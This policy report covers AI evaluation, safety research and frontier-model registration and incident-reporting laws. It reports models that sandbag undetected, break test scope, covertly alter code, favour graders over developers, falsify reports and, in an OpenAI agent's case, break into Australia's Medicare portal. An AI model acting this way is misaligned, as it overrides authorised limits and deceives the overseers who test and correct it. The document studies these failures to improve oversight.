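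ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme later dropped a planned funding round for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to AI progress, which had falsified the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from the systems placed behind it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann now aims to make society more resilient by using fleets of AI agents to produce verified software.

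Formal verification has a good precedent in cybersecurity. In an earlier US military research programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Writing proofs for larger programs took too much human effort, but AI could reduce it. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The 2026 funding call sought teams to build verified components and other teams to attack them.

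Work on physical systems is at an earlier stage. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. It is now working with companies to build and test AI systems for them.

The programme therefore now depends on the kind of general agent it originally meant to put behind a gatekeeper. Relying on such agents is reasonable for proofs, which a proof checker can verify, but riskier for specifications, because an agent that helps to write one could leave out a possible attack. Ammann expects human auditing to focus on specifications and assumptions, and lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain steerable through 2030.

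### Competition from unrestricted agents

The most serious objection to all four proposals is that a developer that limits its systems may lose business to one that does not. Customers want finished work, so an agent that books a trip is worth more to them than a predictor that estimates the chance of a delay. ARIA decided to stop funding specialised models because general models were improving too fast for the specialised work to be worth the money, which is evidence for this objection.

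Bengio and colleagues reply that Scientist AI could speed up research by proposing hypotheses and experiments, and that companies that insist on using agents could add it as a guardrail. A guardrail is easier to sell than a replacement, because customers can keep their agents. But it would have to predict the consequences of an agent's actions well enough to catch the dangerous ones, and checking every action would add cost and delay.

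Dalrymple and colleagues argue that verification could become cheaper than testing. A developer has to repeat a full set of tests for each new model but can reuse a good specification and the tools for checking it. This is plausible for a well-defined job such as translating code, but much less plausible for a general assistant, whose uses keep changing and would need new specifications.

Safety can also help sell a product to customers who have not adopted agents because they have doubts about them. A grid operator might accept a slower system with a safety guarantee because a blackout would cost far more than the delay. A firm that wants its email answered has less reason to accept the delay, and will probably buy the unrestricted agent unless the law makes someone pay for the harm it causes.

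## Testing models for dangerous capabilities and misaligned behaviour

Many customers will keep buying unrestricted agents, so developers and governments need to know what each new model can do and how it is likely to behave. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when someone tries hard to draw out its abilities. A propensity evaluation tests what the model tends to do without that effort. A model can have a dangerous ability but rarely use it, or misbehave often but be too weak to do much harm.

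### From a threat to a threshold

A capability evaluation starts with a threat scenario, such as a criminal with little training using a model to break into a company's network. Testers cannot try this on real companies, so they use substitute tasks. A common one is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to retrieve protected data (the "flag") from a simulated network.

The testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, a process researchers call elicitation. They supply hacking tools, vary the instructions, allow several attempts and switch off safeguards that would make the model refuse. A determined criminal might do the same, so a low score from a less thorough test would be misleading. The score is usually the share of challenges solved. If it reaches a threshold in the developer's safety framework, the developer has to add safeguards, such as closer monitoring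 of users. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber ability in September 2026.

The same score can mean different things to different users. A model that solves a challenge in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). One success may be enough for a criminal who can keep trying, but the same model would be useless to a hospital that needs the job done correctly every time.

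Success on a capability test proves that the model can do the task, but failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, the testers may have failed to draw it out, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Campus Technology reports that Astra could sandbag without detection when researchers told it to evade monitoring. This does not show that Astra sandbags without such an instruction, but it does mean that monitoring alone cannot confirm that a low score was the model's best effort.

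### What a model tends to do

A capability test by the UK's AI Security Institute accidentally revealed a model's propensity to misbehave. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35%. This rate applies to a hacking task without those safeguards and does not measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary office work.

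After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. This is a large improvement, but the true rate may not be zero, since even 100 runs without a violation would be consistent with a rate of up to about 3%.

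Other researchers build simulated high-stakes scenarios. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe models that covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Such scenarios help researchers discover kinds of misbehaviour but provide little evidence of how often models misbehave, because researchers design them to put the model under unusual pressure.

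Propensity tests work only if the model behaves as it would in real use, so they are much less reliable when it recognises that it is being tested. Astra's written reasoning mentioned evaluation far more often than Sol's. The true rate may be higher, because Astra writes down less of its reasoning, according to Transformer, an AI news publication. As a result, Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to the model, doubted how much its own tests could show. Astra's 0% may therefore reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

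### Reading a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their general ability at long tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, however long the model takes.

METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each model about eight times on each one. It then fits a curve that relates the model's success to the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve can be written as:

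chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore three hours, which is the more useful figure for an employer who wants to leave the model unsupervised.

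METR estimated a time horizon of twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could already do most of the tasks, few of the tasks were very long, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a human instead of measuring it.

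METR updated its measurements in November, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Time horizons on the original plot had doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, the 12 hours estimated for Opus 4.6 in February would become about 57 hours by November, but starting from the ends of that estimate's interval gives a range of 25 to 314 hours.

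### Whether a rule could use the number

Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a 50% time horizon above 24 hours. Opus 4.6 could be above or below that threshold, so its developer could easily challenge the requirement in court.

Reanalyses of METR's data suggest that the trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested and could change the doubling time as well.

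Lengthening tasks by the same factor also does not always make them harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty barely rises as task length increases from two to 30 minutes. A model's horizon can therefore go from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

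A more basic objection is that tidy tasks overstate what models can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use models internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because company work comes with vague instructions and no agreed way to score it, but that is the sort of work that matters for forecasting the automation of research. The objection matters less for hacking, where a break-in either succeeds or fails and a benchmark can closely resemble the real task.

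METR's new tasks support the same conclusion. In one, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Governments can therefore use horizons to estimate how soon they will need new tests and safeguards, but horizons are too imprecise to sort individual models into legal categories. For a specific danger, a regulator can rely much more on a direct test that the model passes than on one it fails. If a model repeatedly breaks into realistic networks, the regulator has sufficient reason to require protections. Repeated failure alone is a poor basis for approving a release.

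### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses many such tests to judge the risk of catastrophe. It raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). The report argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. If such misalignment had escaped notice, the report considers safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

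In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models in July was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic omitted from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

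Their reason for agreeing matters as much as the agreement itself. A model too weak to carry out a catastrophic plan is safe whatever it tends to do, but that argument stops holding as models improve. If horizons double every four months, a conclusion about July's models may not hold for the following spring's. An argument based on reliable monitoring could last longer, but that was the part METR found weak.

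Jurkovic and colleagues did a light review, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, but it redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that the company's models would automate research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 and weaker models was very low, but its own tests supported this conclusion better than Anthropic's evidence did. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence, which included a small survey on the use of the model and counted one missing answer as a negative one.

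By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This disagreement is serious even though the risk is low, because an early warning should come before the risk becomes high.

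### Models that learn to please the grader

Most propensity tests assume that a model behaves well in the test because of something that will persist afterwards. Reinforcement learning gives a model another reason to behave well, because a grader, often another model, decides what earns a reward. For example, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a partly trained model for a random odd number, next to a stray block of text about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

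A model that follows its grader and a model that follows its developer behave identically whenever the two want the same thing, as Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out. The researchers, from Apollo and OpenAI, therefore set the two against each other. They wrote fake articles and textbooks implying that graders reward one style of code while OpenAI's leadership prefers another. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated:

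grader gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A − rate of style A when the grader prefers B

In each case the developer prefers the opposite style. If the first copy uses style A 80% of the time and the second uses it 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model unaffected by either preference would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the developer's preference would have a negative gap.

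Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late versions. When the researchers instead set users, developers and a fictional EU regulation against one another, the gaps stayed small, so training had not simply made the model more obedient to everyone.

The result also held for honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed that tool to finish the job. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. What the model had learned about the grader had little effect on the early version's honesty but a large effect on the late version's.

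The researchers checked the measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. The average gap on a coding style was 33 points for one open-weight model and 86 for a copy that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. In three other models, trained to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, the largest gap on short programming tasks always favoured the party the model was trained to flatter.

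This is strong evidence that reward-seeking can develop during training and that researchers can measure it. It is weaker evidence about products, because the o3 versions came from a single run and had not yet had safety training. Safety training might reduce the tendency. It might also just teach a model that graders currently reward honesty. Such a model would pass an honesty test but lie once it inferred that nobody was grading. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend testing saved versions during training, when the change is easier to see than in the finished model.

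### AI that does safety research

If AI speeds up the development of AI, safety research done at human speed will fall behind, which is the main case for automating safety research too. METR's November study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. There is some evidence that automated safety research can work. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten kinds of failure, one at a time. It searched the literature, proposed methods and training data, and trained models with them. For all ten, it found a fix that improved the target benchmarks without reducing the models' capabilities.

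The experiment covered failures that existing benchmarks can measure, such as revealing private information. Its success may not carry over to problems that still lack a good test, and METR's staff found nothing useful in the tests that models designed. The grader-pleasing study also raises the concern that training a model until its scores improve may teach it what graders want without fixing the underlying problem.

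An AI model doing research might also deliberately do the work badly without saying so. Astra could sandbag without being detected when researchers told it to evade monitoring, and a future model might do so unprompted if it believed the research was harmful.

Some safety research looks harmful out of context, such as teaching a model to evade monitors so that others can improve the monitors. An AI system asked to help with such research would do less damage by refusing openly than by secretly doing poor work. Researchers who see a refusal know to find another way to do the work, but if the system quietly abandons a solution, they may conclude that a promising method has failed.

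These risks make automated safety research a priority separate from the problems it is supposed to solve. The most urgent task is checking the AI's work. Laboratories could give each new model the same task, described once as safety research and once as ordinary engineering, and compare the results. They could also ask people to redo a random sample of the experiments that an AI reported as failures. Until such checks exist, an AI's positive results are safer to use than its negative ones, because people can test a proposed fix directly.

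### What better measurement needs

Outside evaluators need access to more than released models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that began in February 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning and non-public information about monitoring. Anthropic went further in October. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the company gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team and no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

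Even when evaluators have access, everyone else has to rely on their word. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic could redact confidential information from the November study, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is a fair concern. An official body could read the full version under a duty of confidentiality, regardless of who the law eventually allows to act as an auditor.

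Evaluators also need shared methods. OpenAI's 48% for Sol came from tests without production safeguards, so comparing it with a rival's figure from tests with safeguards on would be meaningless. Published results should at least state which safeguards were on, how many attempts the model had, what tools it could use and how much effort went into elicitation. A common set of tasks would also help, but testers would have to keep some of them secret and replace them often, or developers would train on them and the scores would saturate again.

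The hardest part of testing models for dangerous capabilities is establishing the test's error rate. Suppose that 10 in every 100 models have some dangerous ability, and that a test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches eight of the ten, about 2% of the models that pass are dangerous, but if it catches only two, the figure is about 8%, close to the 10% expected without any testing. A regulator who knows only that a model passed cannot tell which of these tests it took.

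Researchers can estimate a test's error rate by deliberately creating the problem it is meant to detect, as Højmark and colleagues did with models of known tendencies. For sandbagging, one team would train some models to hide a hacking skill and mix them with ordinary models. A second team would then try to identify the models hiding the skill, without knowing how many there were.

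## Registration and mandatory reporting

A regulator can ask how a company tested a model only if it knows the company is building one. Registration is a duty to give an authority information about a developer or model, and it does not require the authority to judge the model safe. Reporting duties add to that information over time. For example, a developer may have to publish its safety plans or tell the authority when a model causes harm.

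### Which developers the rules cover

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

The state laws also distinguish developers by revenue. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), the opening section of the RAISE Act, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. California makes the same distinction. The two example models, which needed 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, are classified as follows.

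| Rule | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| EU, developer of any size | Covered | Covered |
| California and New York, revenue of $500 million or less | Not covered | Developer must publish a short report on the model and report serious incidents |
| California and New York, revenue above $500 million | Not covered | Developer must also publish a safety framework, send the state risk summaries and, in New York, register |

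Both models are close enough to a threshold for the counting method to matter. An error of 30% leaves the smaller model's status under EU law uncertain and could move the larger model across the American threshold.

New York counts the computing power used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. But its definition of a developer refers to the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use. A firm that fine-tunes another company's frontier model therefore seems to fall outside the law unless it uses an enormous amount of computing power itself. Firms that only use, host or build on other companies' models are also outside it, according to the law firm DWT's guide to the act, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

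Because of the revenue test, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets no fine for some developers that fail to report serious incidents. A start-up with $3 billion from investors, no sales, and the larger example model must report them, but the act's penalty clause names only large frontier developers.

### How compute thresholds go out of date

A threshold can become too high as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. A model as capable as the larger example would then need 4 × 10²⁵ operations after one year, which is below the American threshold, and about 4.4 × 10²⁴ after three, which is below the EU's. A threshold can also become too low, because as chips get cheaper, more companies cross it with models that are no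 longer among the most capable.

Developers can also improve a model without much more training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of SB 1047, an earlier California bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. That month OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and does better when it has more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

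Legislatures would also have to decide how to count the operations. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, they must decide whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model keeps learning after release, they must decide whether every later use counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a legislature could answer each question, but they expect different states to answer differently, so a model might count as frontier in one state and not in another. Developers would also have a reason to keep models just under the threshold, and regulators would then have to investigate how developers counted the operations.

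The usual reply is that an agency can update the threshold. California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, but the department can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then pass. Updating the threshold also cannot help much if training compute stops being a good guide to what a model can do.

Another option would be to cover any model with a dangerous ability, whatever its compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities. Capability evaluations already tend to miss abilities when testers make too little effort, and a law that rewarded less effort would make this problem worse.

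### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company rather than the model. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A spending test would cover the start-up that the revenue test misses. Legislatures can also follow spending more easily than training methods, and the group of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their models do.

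Many of the dangers come from a company's conduct and have little to do with any single model. A thief might steal the idea behind a new training method, or an employee might sabotage the system that monitors models for bad behaviour. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a capable agent that lacks knowledge about making pathogens, and a weaker model in the same company that has it. A rule that covered only the capable model would not address the risk of connecting the two.

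AI developers have been compared with banks, which US law regulates largely as companies because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulators assess drugs one by one, and what a drug maker does after a pill leaves the factory does not usually make that pill more dangerous. Frontier AI is more like banking in this respect, because a developer can change a model, its safeguards and its tools after millions of people have started using it.

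A spending test's main weakness is that it misses cheap models. A small company could train a model on the outputs of a frontier model for far less than $1 billion and publish the weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan would accept that gap, because governments have few experts and should use them on the five to ten American companies at the frontier. That is a good argument when the duties are heavy, but registration takes little work for developers and governments. A law could reasonably require it of any developer that meets either the compute test or the spending test, and reserve the heavier duties for those that meet the spending test.

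California and New York already combine the two approaches. Their laws cover developers based on training compute, but many of the duties concern the company's procedures, including its security and internal use of models.

### Filing a disclosure in New York

Registration in New York is based on section 1428 of the state's General Business Law. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) gives the text of that section.

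1. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, even in part.
2. The statement gives the company's names, its main address and its New York offices, its owners, and three contacts who will answer questions from government. A private company must list everyone who owns 5% or more, and everyone who did so in the past five years. A public company lists only those who own 50% or more.
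3. The company pays a share of what it costs the state to administer the act.
4. The state publishes a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details.
5. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information materially changes.
6. If a company does not file, or does not correct false information, the state can charge it $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. It can also recover any unpaid share of the costs.

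A company may not operate without a current statement, so the requirement resembles a licence, but the section gives officials no grounds for refusing a complete statement. Nothing in the list concerns the safety of a model.

The daily penalty is small. A company that failed to file for a whole year would owe $365,000, about 0.07% of $500 million, the lowest revenue at which the duty applies. If a large developer fails to submit a required document, the attorney general could also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. With a $1 million penalty added, the total would still be less than 0.3% of $500 million.

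This penalty may be enough for registration alone. A fine has to make complying cheaper than refusing, and filling in a form with names and addresses costs almost nothing. A missing company would also stand out on such a short list. The penalty would be much too small if the state later asked for something that a developer badly wanted to hide. Section 1428 allows such a request, since the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and DWT notes that the act gives the state wide power to make rules.

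New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the act.

### Registering the models themselves

New York's list will identify frontier developers but not their individual models. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser et al., 2024) proposes a fuller register, in which developers would enter each model before its public release. Each entry would include the model's parameter count, training compute, the amount and origin of its data, a general description of its design, the developer's test results, and the model's security protections. Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year. They could group related models into families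 and keep details only for the most capable.

McKernon and colleagues point to registers in other industries. The EU, for example, requires companies to register chemicals they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year and to submit data on their toxicity. McKernon and colleagues' proposal for AI would leave out licensing and mandatory standards, so that developers mostly report information they already have.

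The proposal relies heavily on customers for enforcement. A bank or hospital would have to check that a model was on the register before using it, so an unregistered developer would lose sales even if no regulator noticed. This is the best idea in the proposal because it makes the register useful without a large inspectorate. It works poorly for open-weight models, whose users may be anonymous.

Under the EU's narrower duty, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the 10²⁵ threshold or of learning that it will, which may happen before training begins. The developer may argue that its model lacks the capabilities the threshold is meant to indicate, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

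| | New York disclosure | Proposed model registry | EU notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The company | Each model or family of models | Each model above the threshold |
| When it is due | Before development, deployment or operation in the state | Before public release | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold or expecting to |
| Technical content | None so far | Size, compute, data, design, tests and security | Evidence that the model meets the threshold |
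| Penalty for failure | $1,000 a day, with larger penalties possible | A percentage of annual turnover | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

On revenue of $500 million, 3% is $15 million, about 41 times a full year of New York's daily penalties. China also requires developers to file before release, but its authorities can reject a filing, which makes the system closer to licensing.

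The United States briefly had a national reporting rule. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies tell the Commerce Department when they were using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. They had to describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of their safety tests. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 1,000 times lower. Owners of computing clusters with a peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, about that of 101,000 H100 chips, also had to report.

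In September 2024 the department proposed turning this into a regular quarterly report, but President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the proposal took effect. State statutes are harder to undo than an executive order, but a later Trump order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome. A House bill from June 2026, described in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities.

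### Publishing a safety framework

California and New York require every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover the usual danger signs and precautions, and also explain how the company uses outside testers, secures unreleased model weights, and handles risks from using a model internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

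Developers must also produce a transparency report for each new model. A small developer only has to list the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

The laws let each company decide what its framework contains, but New York can penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework. This makes previously voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to "ten days of outside testing before every release" breaks the law if it stops after eight. It could defend eight days more easily if it had committed only to "appropriate testing".

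In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) treat the required level of detail as an open question that California has to settle early. The title describes a strategy of letting companies design their own precautions, making them disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies the means to check it. SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, and the Illinois law also requires audits. Until somebody checks a company's claims, the public has the company's description of its own conduct and a penalty for false statements. Even unchecked disclosure is an improvement, because outsiders can compare one year's framework with the next and ask why a commitment was removed.

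### Reporting an incident

A frontier developer in New York must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of determining that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. California allows 15 days. In both states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the authority best placed to respond, such as the police, within 24 hours. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) states that the report must include the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

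A company may not understand an incident by a three-day deadline, so New York lets developers amend a report later. An early, partial report is usually more useful to people protecting a system than a later, complete one, because they can fix a vulnerability before they know exactly how an intruder used it.

Large developers must also send New York a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This may be the most valuable duty, because hardly anyone outside a company sees what it does with a model before release. If the federal government adopts a reporting rule at least as strict as New York's, the state can let developers follow the federal rule instead and send the state copies of their reports.

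Much depends on what counts as a critical safety incident. Both laws recognise four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
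- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Three of the four apply only if someone has been hurt or something has been destroyed. A company could lose the weights of its best model to a foreign government and have no duty under these laws to report it if no injury followed.

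### The Medicare portal

A case from 2026 shows how much such a definition can miss. On 18 June, an OpenAI model got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), by Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks AI incidents, says that the model reached four government systems. It had made the Medicare server run instructions sent through a public page, without an account or password.

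OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, when it reviewed old training and test records after its models' break-in at Hugging Face. On 10 September it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff read the email the next day, told Australia's cyber intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 23 September.

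Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact of the breach "relatively minor" and said the model had accessed aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). He described the delay in reporting the breach as utterly unacceptable. OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish its investigation first, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

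The incident was probably not reportable under California's SB 53, which was in force at the time, or under New York's law, which has the same definition of a reportable incident. Nobody stole the model's weights, and nobody was hurt. Both laws associate unsupervised cyberattacks with catastrophic risk, but the damage was far below the required scale. Deception by a model can also make an incident reportable. OpenAI's monitoring missed the intrusion for two months, but the published accounts do not say that the model deceived the company to avoid detection. Even if the incident had been reportable, the report would have gone to officials in California or New York, who would have had no duty to pass it on to Australia.

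The EU's code of practice comes closer, because its list of serious incidents includes serious cybersecurity breaches, which developers should report within five days. A developer could still argue that a breach exposing only aggregated statistics was not serious.

Suppose that a rule had covered the incident and that OpenAI found it on 15 August. The deadlines would then have fallen as follows.

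| Deadline | Latest date for a report | Days after the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 18 August | 61 |
| EU code, 5 days | 20 August | 63 |
| California, 15 days | 30 August | 73 |
| What happened | 10 September | 84 |

The strictest deadline would have saved 23 days. No reporting deadline could have shortened the 58 days before that, because the company had not yet detected the incident. A deadline that starts on discovery could also reward a company for not looking. Regulators therefore also need a rule requiring developers to review their agents' records promptly. New York already has a basis for such a rule, because it requires a safety framework to explain how the company identifies incidents.

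Another 12 days passed between OpenAI's email and the agency's first request for details. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, and the email was not addressed to a specific person. A good reporting law would therefore also give developers a single place to send reports, with staff on duty who know how to handle them.

Australia plans to write its own rule. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider mandatory reporting with deadlines, including for "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). That wording would cover the Medicare case because it depends on what the model did and does not require an injury. It could also cover many trivial events, such as an agent opening a folder it should have left alone. A company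 running millions of agents might have thousands of such cases a week. A workable rule could require immediate reports only when an agent gets into someone else's system without permission, and quarterly totals for the rest.

### Whether regulators can use the information

Critics of registration say that governments collect information they cannot use. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who support some regulation, describe a "dearth of technical expertise" in government. New York's new oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). An office of that size could not properly assess even one frontier developer's quarterly risk summary.

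McKernon and colleagues reply that a register helps to create the missing expertise, since officials learn about a field by handling its information in a standard form. This argument has some merit, but only if the office hires people who can learn. The fee in section 1428 should help, because developers pay the office's costs and its budget does not depend entirely on the legislature. New York is also opening a research centre where more than 80 researchers are to test advanced AI systems independently, according to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). The centre could give the office some of the technical advice it lacks.

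The criticism also applies to some duties much more than others. Officials don't need technical training to look up whom to call or sue in a list of companies and contacts when something goes wrong. Anyone can read a published safety framework, so academics and journalists can find faults that the regulator misses. But only officials see the quarterly summaries, so if they can't understand one, nobody outside the company will.

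### What the public learns

New York exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from its public-records law, even when the office passes them to another agency. From 2028 the office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymised totals, but the act doesn't require it to publish anything. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) criticises the law mainly for keeping the reports secret.

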